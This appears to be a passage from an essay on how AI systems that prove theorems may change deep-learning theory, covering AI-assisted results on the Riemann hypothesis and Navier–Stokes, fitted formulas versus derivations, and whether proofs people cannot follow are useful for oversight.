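AI systems could still solve precise technical problems quickly. Hayou's proof that learning rates transfer covers only linear networks, and nobody has a law for the edge of stability with random batches. Both problems suit a system that can try thousands of arguments. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), written after an AI system had refuted a famous conjecture in geometry, one mathematician found it easier to imagine a model with serious mathematical gaps producing a counterexample than a proof. Six months later, Claude and Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis. At that pace, any precisely stated question could be settled within a decade.

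AI might also make some theory unnecessary. If a system can design, run and interpret experiments cheaply, an engineer may prefer a fitted formula to a derivation. A fitted learning rate has already outperformed μP at 12 billion parameters. The argument is strong when people can test settings on smaller models, but much weaker for a single very large run or for rare failures.

The AI systems that prove theorems can also write training code and try out new optimisers, so the methods that theory has to explain may change faster too. Ma and Chen's theorem covers plain gradient descent on convex losses, while developers switched from Adam to Muon for some of their largest models within about two years of Muon's invention. Theorists would catch up with practice only if AI helped them more than it helped engineers. Results about things that change slowly, such as the statistics of natural language,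 are the least likely to go out of date.

### Theories that people cannot follow

Cohn writes that current models solve problems much better than they explain the solutions, which are often messy, poorly motivated and full of needless calculation. In Cohn's view, an impenetrable solution is barely progress, because knowledge becomes useful only when other people can absorb and extend it. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks three new AI-assisted results by how well people have digested them and puts the Riemann proof last.

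A solution may even do some harm. Early in September, before OpenAI's agents settled the Navier–Stokes question, Tao (2026) warned that an AI-generated answer could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. Mathematicians valued the problem largely for the methods they hoped to develop while solving it.

Models can also help people understand the proofs. Within two days of the Riemann announcement, Rubinstein (2026) had used Claude, Codex and Gemini to draft a 265-page guide, which he links from *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The guide still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. Three days later, a formal proof of about 76,000 lines replaced the 17-million-line one. But a readable account also needs to be checked. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen which shows that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes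 result does not correspond to the written one, so the computer's check of the theorem did not cover the written proof.

For oversight, understanding what a theorem says matters more than being able to follow its proof. The Riemann hypothesis is short, and experts had vetted its formal version before anybody proved it, so people can rely on the result without following the argument. A regulator could treat a theorem about a network in the same way if people could judge whether its assumptions fit the network and whether its conclusion describes a harm they care about. If an AI system also invented the definitions, and nobody could say what they measured, the proof would be no use for oversight.

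Understanding a proof also matters when one of its assumptions fails, as the descent lemma's does at the edge of stability. The lemma's proof is short enough that theorists could see what it leaves out, but they would have much less idea where to look in a proof of 17 million lines. Simon and colleagues prefer simple insight to technical complexity and require their theory to be intuitive, and a machine-checked proof can be correct without meeting either standard.
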